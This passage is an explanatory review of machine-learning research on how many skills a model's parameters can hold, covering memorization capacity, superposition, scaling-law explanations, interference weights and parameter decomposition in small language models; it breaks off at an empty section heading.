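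At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 36 trillion tokens, it would have one bit of memory for every 1,250 tokens. This extrapolates far beyond the sizes in the experiment, but even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten, the model would have too few parameters to fit its training data exactly.

Whether the model also has fewer dimensions than skills depends on how much memory each skill takes. The figures below assume that the items are unrelated and that the model stores every type of item equally efficiently.

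| What counts as one skill | Bits per skill | Skills that fit in 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 29 billion |
| One token out of 2,048 | 11 | 2.6 billion |
| A sequence of 64 random tokens | 704 | 41 million |

The model could hold more skills than it has parameters only if each skill were a yes-or-no answer. The simplest networks show the same effect. Morris and colleagues cite older work in which single-layer networks store up to 2 bits per parameter. This matches the threshold of 2n random tasks for the Geometry model under cross-entropy, because each of those tasks amounts to one yes-or-no answer. Adler and Shavit's bounds also limit bits, but general skills such as addition have no obvious size in bits.

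Estimates of memory per parameter vary with the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits for small models that memorized random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier studies that found 2 to 4 bits, with the 2-bit figure measured on made-up facts. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize every fact in the public database Wikidata.

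If every fact counts as a skill, smaller models cannot learn them all, though they may still have more parameters than there are facts. At a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, a fact that is unrelated to the others and contains more than 2 bits takes up more than one parameter.

### When the data exceed the model's memory

A model without enough capacity to memorize its training data may learn fewer, more general skills. Morris and colleagues trained models on real text and found that predictions on unseen text began to improve only once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that when a model can no longer memorize examples individually, it has to share information between them.

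*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar change in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The paper's version had 10,000 features, each active in 0.1% of inputs, and a layer with two dimensions. With a small dataset, the network gave each training example its own direction, spaced evenly around a circle. With thousands of examples, it represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others.

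A lack of room may not have caused the change. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, varied the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small and should make it harder to pack in many examples. This did not move the point at which the network switched to features. The network switched when each feature appeared about ten times in the dataset, which suggests that it needed enough repetition to distinguish the features. The pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions. The experiment also concerns directions in activation space, so it supports a similar account of skills only by analogy.

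### Removing and rounding weights

Pruning, which sets some of a trained model's weights to zero, gives evidence of spare capacity. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh removed 60% of the weights, more than 100 billion, from Meta's language model OPT-175B. They adjusted the remaining weights to compensate but did not retrain the model, and its loss on ordinary text increased negligibly.

However, OPT-175B was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so it may have had much more spare capacity than a small Qwen3 model. Average loss is also a poor measure of damage to rare skills. If a skill matters for only one token in a million, a model can lose it completely with almost no effect on the average.

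If a model kept every skill after pruning, that would show that the skills fit in fewer dimensions. But they could still overlap there, so the model could still have more skills than dimensions. In the umbrella arrangement, for example, three dimensions are enough for a hundred skills.

Storing weights at low precision tests for spare precision rather than spare dimensions, because a rounded weight can take fewer values but still provides a dimension. Morris and colleagues note that language models keep much of their usefulness at fewer than 2 bits per parameter. In their own experiments, increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Much of each weight's precision is therefore unnecessary for storing information, but these results don't show how many weights a model needs.

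The spare precision seems to shrink with longer training. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found that rounding the weights after training does more harm to models trained on more data. This suggests that such models use their weights more fully, which could happen with or without a shortage of dimensions.

### How many dimensions a fine-tune needs

Fine-tuning can work in a tiny part of parameter space. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) chose random directions in parameter space and let training adjust only how far the weights moved along each. The language model RoBERTa has more than 100 million weights, but adjusting about 200 numbers this way was enough to reach 90% of its performance under full fine-tuning on the task of judging whether two sentences have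 the same meaning.

Training can succeed in so few random directions only if good solutions are plentiful. In three dimensions, a random line will almost certainly miss a given point but will meet any plane it is not parallel to. More generally, a random flat subspace typically meets another only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. If 200 random dimensions are enough, the set of good solutions must therefore extend in all but about 200 dimensions, which are the ones the task constrains. Real sets of solutions are curved, so this is only an approximation.

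This is evidence that the model had ample room for one more task, but not that it had ample room for all the skills it learned in pretraining, its initial training on general text. RoBERTa had already learned a lot about the meaning of sentences, so fine-tuning only had to adapt this knowledge. Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that larger models tended to need fewer dimensions after the same number of pretraining steps. If every new skill needed 200 dimensions of its own, 100 million weights would have room for 500,000 skills. More could fit if fine-tuned models share a subspace.

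Fine-tuning needs more dimensions when it has to add unrelated information. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored about 2 bits of random data per adapter parameter, which is again a lower bound. At that rate, memorizing a 704-bit sequence takes about 350 parameters, more than it took to adapt RoBERTa to a whole task.

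### Better models without more parameters

Models have also improved a great deal at a fixed size. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, despite a nearly identical architecture. It attributes this mainly to larger datasets that better match the abilities people want and test. Evidently, models like Llama 2 had not reached the limit of what their parameters could do on those tests.

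Better data can raise test scores even if a shortage of dimensions remains. In the Geometry model with 100 random tasks in ten dimensions, the best average loss was about 0.9. If new training data cover only ten of the tasks, the network can learn those ten perfectly, but it gets worse on the other 90 on average. A benchmark that tests only those ten would show a large improvement, although the network still has ten times as many tasks as dimensions.

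Patel and Han compared public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed training budget of 10¹⁹ operations, newer data improved results as much as 12 times more computation, and newer models and training methods as much as 3.7 times more. They suggest that data quality matters less for large models, which may have enough spare capacity to tolerate poor text. They did not test this, as their experiments covered only small models.

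In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and credited this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on the same day that better algorithms account for a large part of the recent gains in capability (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). This is strong evidence that models can improve substantially without a matching increase in computation.

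The amount of computation used in training does not determine the number of parameters. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a budget of 10²⁶ operations could train a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or 100 billion parameters on 170 trillion tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count towards the computation, so the total number could be much larger. Better algorithms could also reduce the computation needed to train more parameters.

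The same limitation applies to other measures of algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cautions that these rates depend on the scale of training and on which older algorithm is used for comparison.

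OpenAI's pretraining loss on its own code has also fallen faster recently. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that it fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 per year since then. Their trend is based on release dates, so it does not separate the effect of better methods and data from that of larger models.

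Pretraining loss doesn't measure how many skills a model has either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Reinforcement learning could add skills or make existing ones more reliable, and an overall score doesn't show which happened.

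## How overlap affects the fall of loss with model size

Larger language models predict text better, and the improvement follows a regular pattern, called a scaling law. For a model with N parameters and plenty of training data, the loss is close to

L = A/N^α + L₀

The constant L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model is. The rest, the avoidable loss, shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of parameters N grows by the same factor, and a larger scaling exponent α makes it shrink faster. DeepMind's Chinchilla models have an exponent of about 0.34, so doubling N removes 21% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes almost eight times as many parameters.

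Overlap between skills could produce this pattern. So could overlap between features, or a network with no overlap that simply leaves rare skills unlearned.

### Rare skills that stay unlearned

Suppose every skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, as in the quanta hypothesis, and the i-th most frequent skill has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a. A network with room for k skills learns the k most frequent ones, and its avoidable loss comes from the rest. If a is greater than 1, the frequencies of the unlearned skills add up to a constant times k^−(a−1). Since k is proportional to the number of parameters, the scaling exponent is a − 1.

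To match Chinchilla, a would have to be 1.34. The frequencies of skills are hard to measure, but words follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is about half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Zipf's law corresponds to a = 1, which gives a scaling exponent of zero. Liu and colleagues point out that this clearly disagrees with observation. The value of 1.08 that Michaud and colleagues inferred for quanta would give an exponent of only 0.08.

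### Overlapping task vectors

Liu and colleagues then trained the Geometry model on 1,000 tasks with random task vectors and varied the number of dimensions. Below about 250 dimensions, the loss fell roughly as a power law. With Zipf frequencies, the exponent was about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's.

This match is weaker evidence for overlap than it seems. The predicted exponent of zero applies to an infinite number of skills, but the simulation had only 1,000. With so few skills, the loss of a network without overlap also falls quickly. The network has 61% of its loss left after learning the 10 most frequent skills and 19% after learning the 250 most frequent. Between these two points, the loss falls as fast as a power law with an exponent of 0.37.

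For random task vectors, extending the earlier projection argument to unequal frequencies gives an estimate of the best possible squared loss. When each skill's axis is weighted by its frequency pᵢ, the subspace that n weights can reach captures a share hᵢ ≈ pᵢ/(pᵢ + κ) of axis i, where κ is set so that the shares add up to n. The expected loss is the sum of pᵢ(1 − hᵢ), which reduces to 1 − n/m when m tasks are equally frequent. The table compares the results for Zipf frequencies, with one dimension per skill in the cases without overlap.

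| Tasks | Task vectors | Loss in 10 dimensions | Loss in 250 dimensions | Average exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No overlap, rare skills ignored | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | Random | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | No overlap, rare skills ignored | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | Random | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

Random overlap raises the loss but barely changes the exponent. The number of tasks affects the exponent much more, and nobody knows the right number for language. The simulation may not match these figures exactly, because its results also depend on the optimizer and the loss function. But the calculation suggests that the match with Chinchilla depends a good deal on the choice of 1,000 tasks.

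In this simulation, loss dropped suddenly near 600 dimensions, well short of the 1,000 skills. Liu and colleagues suggest that superposition may have lowered this threshold. The thresholds for random vectors offer a more specific explanation. Squared loss reaches zero only at 1,000 dimensions, but under cross-entropy, 1,000 random skills can usually all be above chance once there are more than about 500 dimensions. One would therefore expect a drop near 600 with cross-entropy.

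### Overlapping features in a narrow layer

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore, three members of the same team, proposed a different explanation. They studied crowding in activation space, where the limit is the width of a layer. They used the 2022 toy model, in which a narrow layer compresses many features and the network is trained to reconstruct them. Their largest version had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. Each active feature had a random strength between 0 and 2, and on average one feature was active per input.

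Liu, Liu and Gore controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every feature's vector slightly at each training step. The vectors of rare features shrink almost to zero, because few examples push them back up. They also tried negative weight decay, which pulls every vector towards a length of 1. Varying the decay let them compare layers of the same width on the same data with different numbers of represented features.

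With enough positive weight decay, the layer represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, starting with the most frequent, a regime called weak superposition. The loss then came almost entirely from missing features, so the exponent was again a − 1, but the limit was now the layer's width instead of the number of parameters. The loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

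With negative weight decay, the layer represented all the features with overlapping vectors, which is called strong superposition. If only feature j is active, with a strength of 1, its interference with another feature, i, adds at most (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² to the squared error. When a layer has many more vectors than dimensions, well-spread vectors have squared overlaps of about 1/width, close to the Welch bound. The loss therefore falls in proportion to 1/width, so doubling the width halves the loss.

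Liu, Liu and Gore found exponents close to 1 for three very different frequency patterns:

- 1.01 ± 0.05 when frequencies fell exponentially
- 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law with a = 1.2
- 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell along a straight line

For a = 1.2, the formula for weak superposition gives an exponent of only 0.2. At the same width, layers with stronger superposition also had a lower loss. The loss rose in proportion to the average number of active features, but the exponent did not change.

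The rule changes when frequencies fall very steeply. Only about width²/2 vectors can keep their overlaps this small, and the remaining, rarer features overlap more. Their total frequency is proportional to (width²)^−(a−1), so if they dominate the loss, the exponent is 2(a − 1). In the simulations, the exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), so it rose above 1 only when a exceeded 1.5. Liu, Liu and Gore observed this rule but did not prove it because they could not solve for the model's best weights.

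### Tests on language models

They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They focused on the output matrix, the last set of weights in the network. It has one row per token, and the length of each row is the model's width. The inner product of a token's row with the final activations gives the token's score, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. If each token counts as a feature, the rows are the feature vectors.

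No row had a length of zero, so Liu, Liu and Gore concluded that the models represent every token and are in strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, and the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/width for that exponent. The mean squared overlap between rows also roughly followed 1/width, but the values were noisy and the researchers did not fit a curve to them.

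To test the prediction about loss, they ran every model on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/width^α + constant

C and α were the same for all models, while the constant could differ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent for Chinchilla came from published results. The number of parameters in those models grows as width to the power 2.52, and a replication found an exponent of 0.35 for parameters. Multiplying these exponents gives 0.88 ± 0.06 for width.

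Both exponents are close to the predicted 1, but the fit is very flexible. For GPT-2, each constant is estimated from only four models. The constants also affect the exponent, because assuming a higher floor leaves less avoidable loss in the large models, which makes the decline look steeper.

The evidence for strong superposition is also limited. Developers choose vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and widths of at most a few thousand, so the rows have to overlap whatever the model learns. A nonzero row also doesn't show that the model represents the token well. In the toy model, a feature with a zero vector gets the same output for every input. In a language model, a token with a zero row gets a score of 0, which may be higher than other tokens' scores, so making a rare token unlikely requires a row that gives it a negative score. Liu, Liu and Gore themselves suggest that language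 models may end up with nonzero rows because of how scores are converted into probabilities.

Overlap would decline with width even without learning, because random vectors have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/width. In the toy model, the overlaps between frequent features usually varied less than those between random vectors, which shows that training had spread these features out. Liu, Liu and Gore did not make this comparison for the language models.

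Overlaps in real models can also be far larger than the geometry requires. Luisto found an average overlap of 0.27 between token embeddings in the smallest GPT-2 model. The mean squared overlap is therefore at least 0.27², or 0.07, which is more than 50 times the geometric minimum of about 1/768. Such a high average means that the embeddings share a common direction. The model uses the same embedding matrix for its input and output, so activations along that direction raise the scores of all tokens by similar amounts. An equal shift in all scores cancels out when the model converts them into probabilities. Much of the overlap may therefore be harmless, so its raw size is a poor measure of interference.

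Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but do not show what makes the loss fall across the whole network. They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or feature statistics change.

### Width and number of parameters

An exponent for width has to be converted before it can be compared with an exponent for parameters. In the four open families, the number of parameters grows roughly as width to the power 2.51, so doubling the width multiplies the number of parameters by about 5.7. Dividing the width exponent of 0.91 by 2.51 gives a parameter exponent of about 0.36.

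The Geometry model gave 0.34. Models based on overlapping task vectors in parameter space and on overlapping features in activation space therefore fit the same data about equally well, and the scaling exponent is not enough to determine which kind of overlap, if either, is responsible. A good fit for the width model is therefore not evidence that language models have more skills than parameter dimensions.

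Liu, Liu and Gore's theory covers only the loss from representing features in a layer of limited width, but language models also lose accuracy because they have a limited number of layers. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that the two losses should be similar in size if developers choose nearly optimal combinations of width and depth, in which case the total would still fall roughly as 1/width. But they don't know how the loss from limited depth behaves, so they can't predict the exponent for parameters. They also expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mainly added layers.

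*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fills this gap with a second rule, under which the loss from limited depth is proportional to 1/depth. A standard language model has a number of parameters roughly proportional to depth × width². If we leave out constant factors, the avoidable loss for N parameters is

A/width + B/depth = A/width + B × width²/N

The loss is smallest when width³ = AN/(2B). Width and depth should then both grow as the cube root of N, and the loss falls as N^−1/3. This exponent of 0.33 is again close to Chinchilla's. The paper reports that the Pythia models are consistent with both rules, but calls this evidence less conclusive than its evidence on training time because Pythia covers a limited range of sizes. It uses other model families as further support.

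Varying a model's shape while keeping its number of parameters fixed would help separate the explanations. In the Geometry model, only the number of parameters matters. If width were the only limit, the widest models would have the lowest loss, even though doubling the width leaves room for only a quarter of the layers. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) used this approach, with 152 shapes and twelve parameter budgets, to look for a link between loss and gradient superposition, a measure of how strongly a network responds to changes in its input and how far those responses share directions. At budgets from 10 million to 50 million parameters, it found a range of shapes with both low loss and low gradient superposition. This is an association, and because the gradients are taken with respect to the input, they do not show whether task vectors overlap.

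### Loss over the course of training

Scaling laws also describe how loss falls as training continues. If rare skills stay unlearned, the exponent depends on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, which gives an exponent of (a − 1)/a for training steps. If each skill takes equally long, as in the Domino effect, the exponent is a − 1, the same as for parameters. Liu and colleagues note that the original Chinchilla fit gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for training, while a replication gave 0.34 and 0.37. When they trained small networks on 500 parity tasks, the best-performing Adam settings tended to give exponents between the values from the two formulas.

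Superposition of features may also change the speed of learning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a network to multiply each of 1,024 sparse features by its own fixed number. One version had a dimension for every feature. Another first mixed the features at random into 128 to 512 dimensions and learned the task in this compressed space.

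Without superposition, the network learned frequent features first. If feature i has frequency proportional to i^−a and multiplier i^−b, the loss falls with an exponent of (a + 2b − 1)/a. For a = 1.1 and equal multipliers, the exponent is only 0.09. With superposition, it was about 1 for all the frequencies and multipliers tested. The random mixing spreads every feature over many dimensions, so the network improves on rare and frequent features at a similar pace. After 1,000 units of training time, the network without superposition had learned about 400 features, while the network with superposition had made progress on all 1,024.

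The faster decline lasts only through the middle of training. A compressed network's loss eventually levels off above zero because the network has too few dimensions to remove all the interference, while the full-width network can reduce its loss to zero. The networks also differ in more than overlap, since only the compressed ones had a ReLU and adjustable biases at the output. Chen and colleagues stress that the exponent of 1 appears only when both are present, and they leave open why the exponent is 1.

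Language models learn more slowly than this. The fitted Chinchilla exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 are far below 1, and *Neural Scaling Universality* uses an exponent of one third for training time. It traces this value to softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities. As a model learns to make confident predictions, softmax becomes strongly nonlinear and the gradients shrink, which slows learning. This explanation doesn't require overlapping features or the opposed gradients of zero-sum learning.

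### Other explanations of scaling laws

Loss can fall as a power of model size even when a network has only one skill to learn. For example, a larger ReLU network can fit a smooth curve more closely because it can use more straight pieces. Some theories explain scaling in language models similarly, as increasingly fine approximation of a complicated function. In these theories, the exponent depends on the structure of the data.

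A loss proportional to 1/width can also arise without superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore cite an earlier model in which many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors. Averaging n independent errors divides the mean squared error by n, so the loss falls inversely with width. They consider this explanation less relevant to language models because it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires.

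The statistics of language provide another possible explanation. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of text to predict how loss falls as the amount of training data grows. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. The other is how much each additional token of context reduces uncertainty about the next one. The formula has no adjustable parameters and closely matched the results for GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch on children's stories and Wikipedia text.

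Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties directly in the text, which is a stricter test than fitting an exponent afterwards. But their theory applies when the limit is data rather than model size. It therefore offers an alternative explanation of the training exponent but does not explain the exponent for parameters.

Many theories, including the quanta hypothesis, derive the power law in the loss from power laws already in the data, such as Zipf's law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions whether such theories describe language modelling. It studies simpler sequences, including random walks on graphs, which can reproduce the statistics of short word sequences. Under strong superposition, the loss can also follow a power law without power-law frequencies, as its exponent stays near 1 even when frequencies fall exponentially or linearly.

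### The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation organization METR, found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

The chart shows log-perplexity, another name for the cross-entropy loss per token. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. At the earlier rate, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 per year, so the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% per year. At the recent rate of 0.156, that probability rises by about 17% per year.

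Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from there to GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz also relays doubts about the measurement, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token, and because its held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz considers this unlikely.

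In *gw's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and around March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. Several delayed improvements, followed by rapid increases in scale, could produce a sharp bend in the curve. gw treats this as the default explanation against which to judge other theories, but not as established.

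The acceleration concerns progress over time, so it does not show that the scaling exponent has changed. If a company makes its models ten times as large and the exponent is 0.34, the avoidable loss falls by 54%, whether the increase takes two years or two months. The loss falls 12 times as fast on average in the second case, but the exponent is the same. Better data or training methods could also lower the constant A in the scaling law without changing the exponent.

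The chart also doesn't show whether the limit is the number of parameters, the width of the layers or something else. Kaplan published a similar curve of loss by date for Anthropic's models. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's data plotted against the computation used in training. That would show how much of the decline came from larger training runs, but it wouldn't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, because computation depends on both. Measuring the exponent for model size would require models of several sizes trained with the same method, and separating width from parameter count would require several shapes at each size.

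## Overlapping computations found inside trained weights

Researchers can examine a network's weights directly to see whether skills overlap in them, which scaling exponents cannot show. They find a lot of sharing in both toy models and small language models, but it is harder to tell whether this sharing comes from a shortage of dimensions.

### Connections that no task needs

When a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, the connections between features overlap too. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, every input feature has some effect on every output feature. When the model stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, ten weights determine 25 connections. The task needs only five of them, one from each feature to itself. The other 20, which interpretability researchers call interference weights, exist only because the features share the two dimensions.

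Olah, Turner and Conerly at Anthropic studied a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). Its 2,000 weights determine 10,000 connections, of which the task needs 100. The rest are interference weights. They trained the network twice from different random starting points. The needed connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Interference weights therefore reflect how each network happened to arrange its features, not the task.

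The paper gives two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a connection's value and the value it would have in an ideal network with room for every feature. The second counts a connection as interference if removing it does not raise the loss. If a connection should be 1 but is 0.9, the interference is −0.1 under the first definition, while the whole connection counts as real under the second because removing it would raise the loss.

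In a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, interference weights and real connections had similar sizes, so researchers could not remove the interference simply by ignoring small connections. Olah and colleagues found no set-up in which this pattern fully lasted until training converged, and they describe all their results as preliminary.

### Interference in a tiny language model

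In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. Each of the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary has an input vector and an output vector of 256 numbers each. The inner product of one token's input vector and another's output vector is a direct connection between them, which determines how much the first token raises the score of the second as the next token. About 2.1 million weights determine all 16.8 million of these connections, so training can't weaken one connection without changing a vector that thousands of others also depend on. The overlap between tokens in activation space therefore makes their connections overlap too.

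To study connections one at a time, the researchers rewrote the model as a much larger network with 331 million connections, each with its own weight. Some of these connections run through attention. The network replaces the model's neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, and a correction term keeps the network's output identical to the original model's.

They could then set a single connection to zero and measure its effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the model's output probabilities change, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average, so it is negative for a harmful connection.

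For a direct connection of strength w to a token that has probability p, the effectiveness is approximately

½w²p(1 − p)

whenever the source token appears, and the researchers averaged this over about 537 million tokens of text. For example, a connection of strength 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045. A connection of strength 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.026, almost 60 times as much. A strong connection thus has little effect if the rest of the model makes its target very unlikely.

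Whether a connection helps also depends on which token comes next. Suppose a connection of strength 1 leads to a token with a probability of 30%. Removing the connection lowers that probability to about 14%. This raises the loss by 0.79 if the token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 if it doesn't, so the connection helps on average if the token comes next more than 21% of the time. Most connections help in some places and hurt in others, so the team estimated their average effect by measuring each of 7,765 randomly chosen connections over a billion tokens.

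In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only do harm. It does very little harm because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions". It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". The model still predicts "E" because the direct connections, the attention heads and the neurons all give it a fairly high score, although each gives its highest score to a different wrong token.

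Harmful connections of every size were mixed in with helpful ones across the model. Effectiveness was a better guide than size to whether a connection was helpful. The vast majority of the most effective connections were helpful, and in each of the six groups, the most effective helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful connections were still mixed in the middle of the effectiveness range.

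Removing the least effective 45% of connections raised the loss on new text, originally 3.38, by only 0.0001. Removing 70% raised it by 0.01, and removing 85% by 0.07. But the model performed much worse with only 1% of the connections left, roughly as many connections as the original model has parameters. In the random sample, the total benefit from helpful connections was about 13 times the total damage from harmful ones.

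About 48% of the sampled connections had a positive average effect, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. If the sample is representative, the model has about 158 million helpful connections, more than 50 times its number of parameters. Many of these connections probably follow from the same rule, so counting each one as a separate skill would probably overstate how many skills the model has. For example, if 50 French word beginnings can each combine with 40 endings, that one regularity produces 2,000 helpful connections. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better description of the model, such as one that groups tokens by language or part of speech, would need far fewer connections.

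The amount of interference may also depend on how long the model is trained. Its loss was still falling when training stopped after 98 million tokens, so further training might have removed some of the harmful connections.

### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition is a way to look for units larger than single connections by writing a network's weights as a sum of components, each of which should do one job. A component is part of the trained weights, whereas a task vector is a direction for improving them.

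The method of Braun and colleagues, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components to meet three goals:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's weights.
- **Minimality:** on any input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as few directions in as few layers as possible.

For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the top contributors and adjusts them so that the output better matches the original network's. Without the simplicity goal, a single component containing the whole network would be a perfect solution.

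Decomposing the weights into components worked well on toy models whose correct decomposition was known. In a network with 40 features in ten dimensions, the components had an average overlap of 0.996 with the true weight vectors, though they were about 6% too short. In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, Braun and colleagues found a component for each function. Removing half the components barely changed the output when they were not needed for the current input, but caused large errors when they were. Bhagat and colleagues later traced this network's low loss to the mixing of its inputs, so the 100 components are weaker evidence that it computes 100 functions.

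Weights may not always split naturally into a sum with one part for each skill. Olah and colleagues give the example of two features stored as opposite directions of a single number. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. Separate networks for the two features would each need a weight of 2, but adding these weights would give 4 instead of 2. The two skills share the same weight and interfere only when both features are active.

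The original method required too much compute for language models because each component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller components, each of which reads one direction in a layer's input and writes one direction in its output. Researchers applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 small. Later, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition covered about 28 million of them, because it left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back.

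Bushnaq and colleagues' version has a stricter test of whether the components are real, which requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded components is switched on, fully or partly. During training, they try random combinations and also search for the most damaging ones. The test is meant to rule out a method that invents a separate component for every training example, each producing the right output for that example alone. Only one of these components would be necessary at a time, but they would reveal nothing about how the network works. They would fail the test because they would ruin each other's outputs if several were active together.

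They found about 10,000 active components, and the model used an average of 205 of them for each token. The total number of active components does not seem to depend on how many the method can use. When they varied the available number from half to four times the original, a slightly stricter count of active components stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

The components reproduce much, but not all, of the model's behaviour. The table shows their loss on new text and the share of the original training computation that the model needed to reach the same loss.

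| Components in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

If each component is one skill, this model has far more parameter dimensions than skills, with about 2,800 weights per component. However, the decomposition may miss rare skills, which could account for some of the lost performance. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs in some decompositions that one component did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether its input was positive or negative. There could therefore be more skills than components, but there would have to be thousands of times more to exceed the number of weights.

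Components that the decomposition labels as unneeded can still affect the output. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination of them changed the model's predictions by 0.83 nats, the unit also used for the loss. After 320 steps, the change was 40 nats. Unused computations may each leave a little interference, and a long search can find combinations in which it adds up. Alternatively, the method may wrongly label some components as unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition considerably more robust.

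Some computations were spread across attention heads. In the second layer, two components, each spanning several heads, together directed attention to recent tokens. Removing their interaction removed this attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it. The two components were active on 97% and almost 100% of tokens. According to a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the forum LessWrong, the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. The team still considers the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models.

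### Removing neurons to keep one skill

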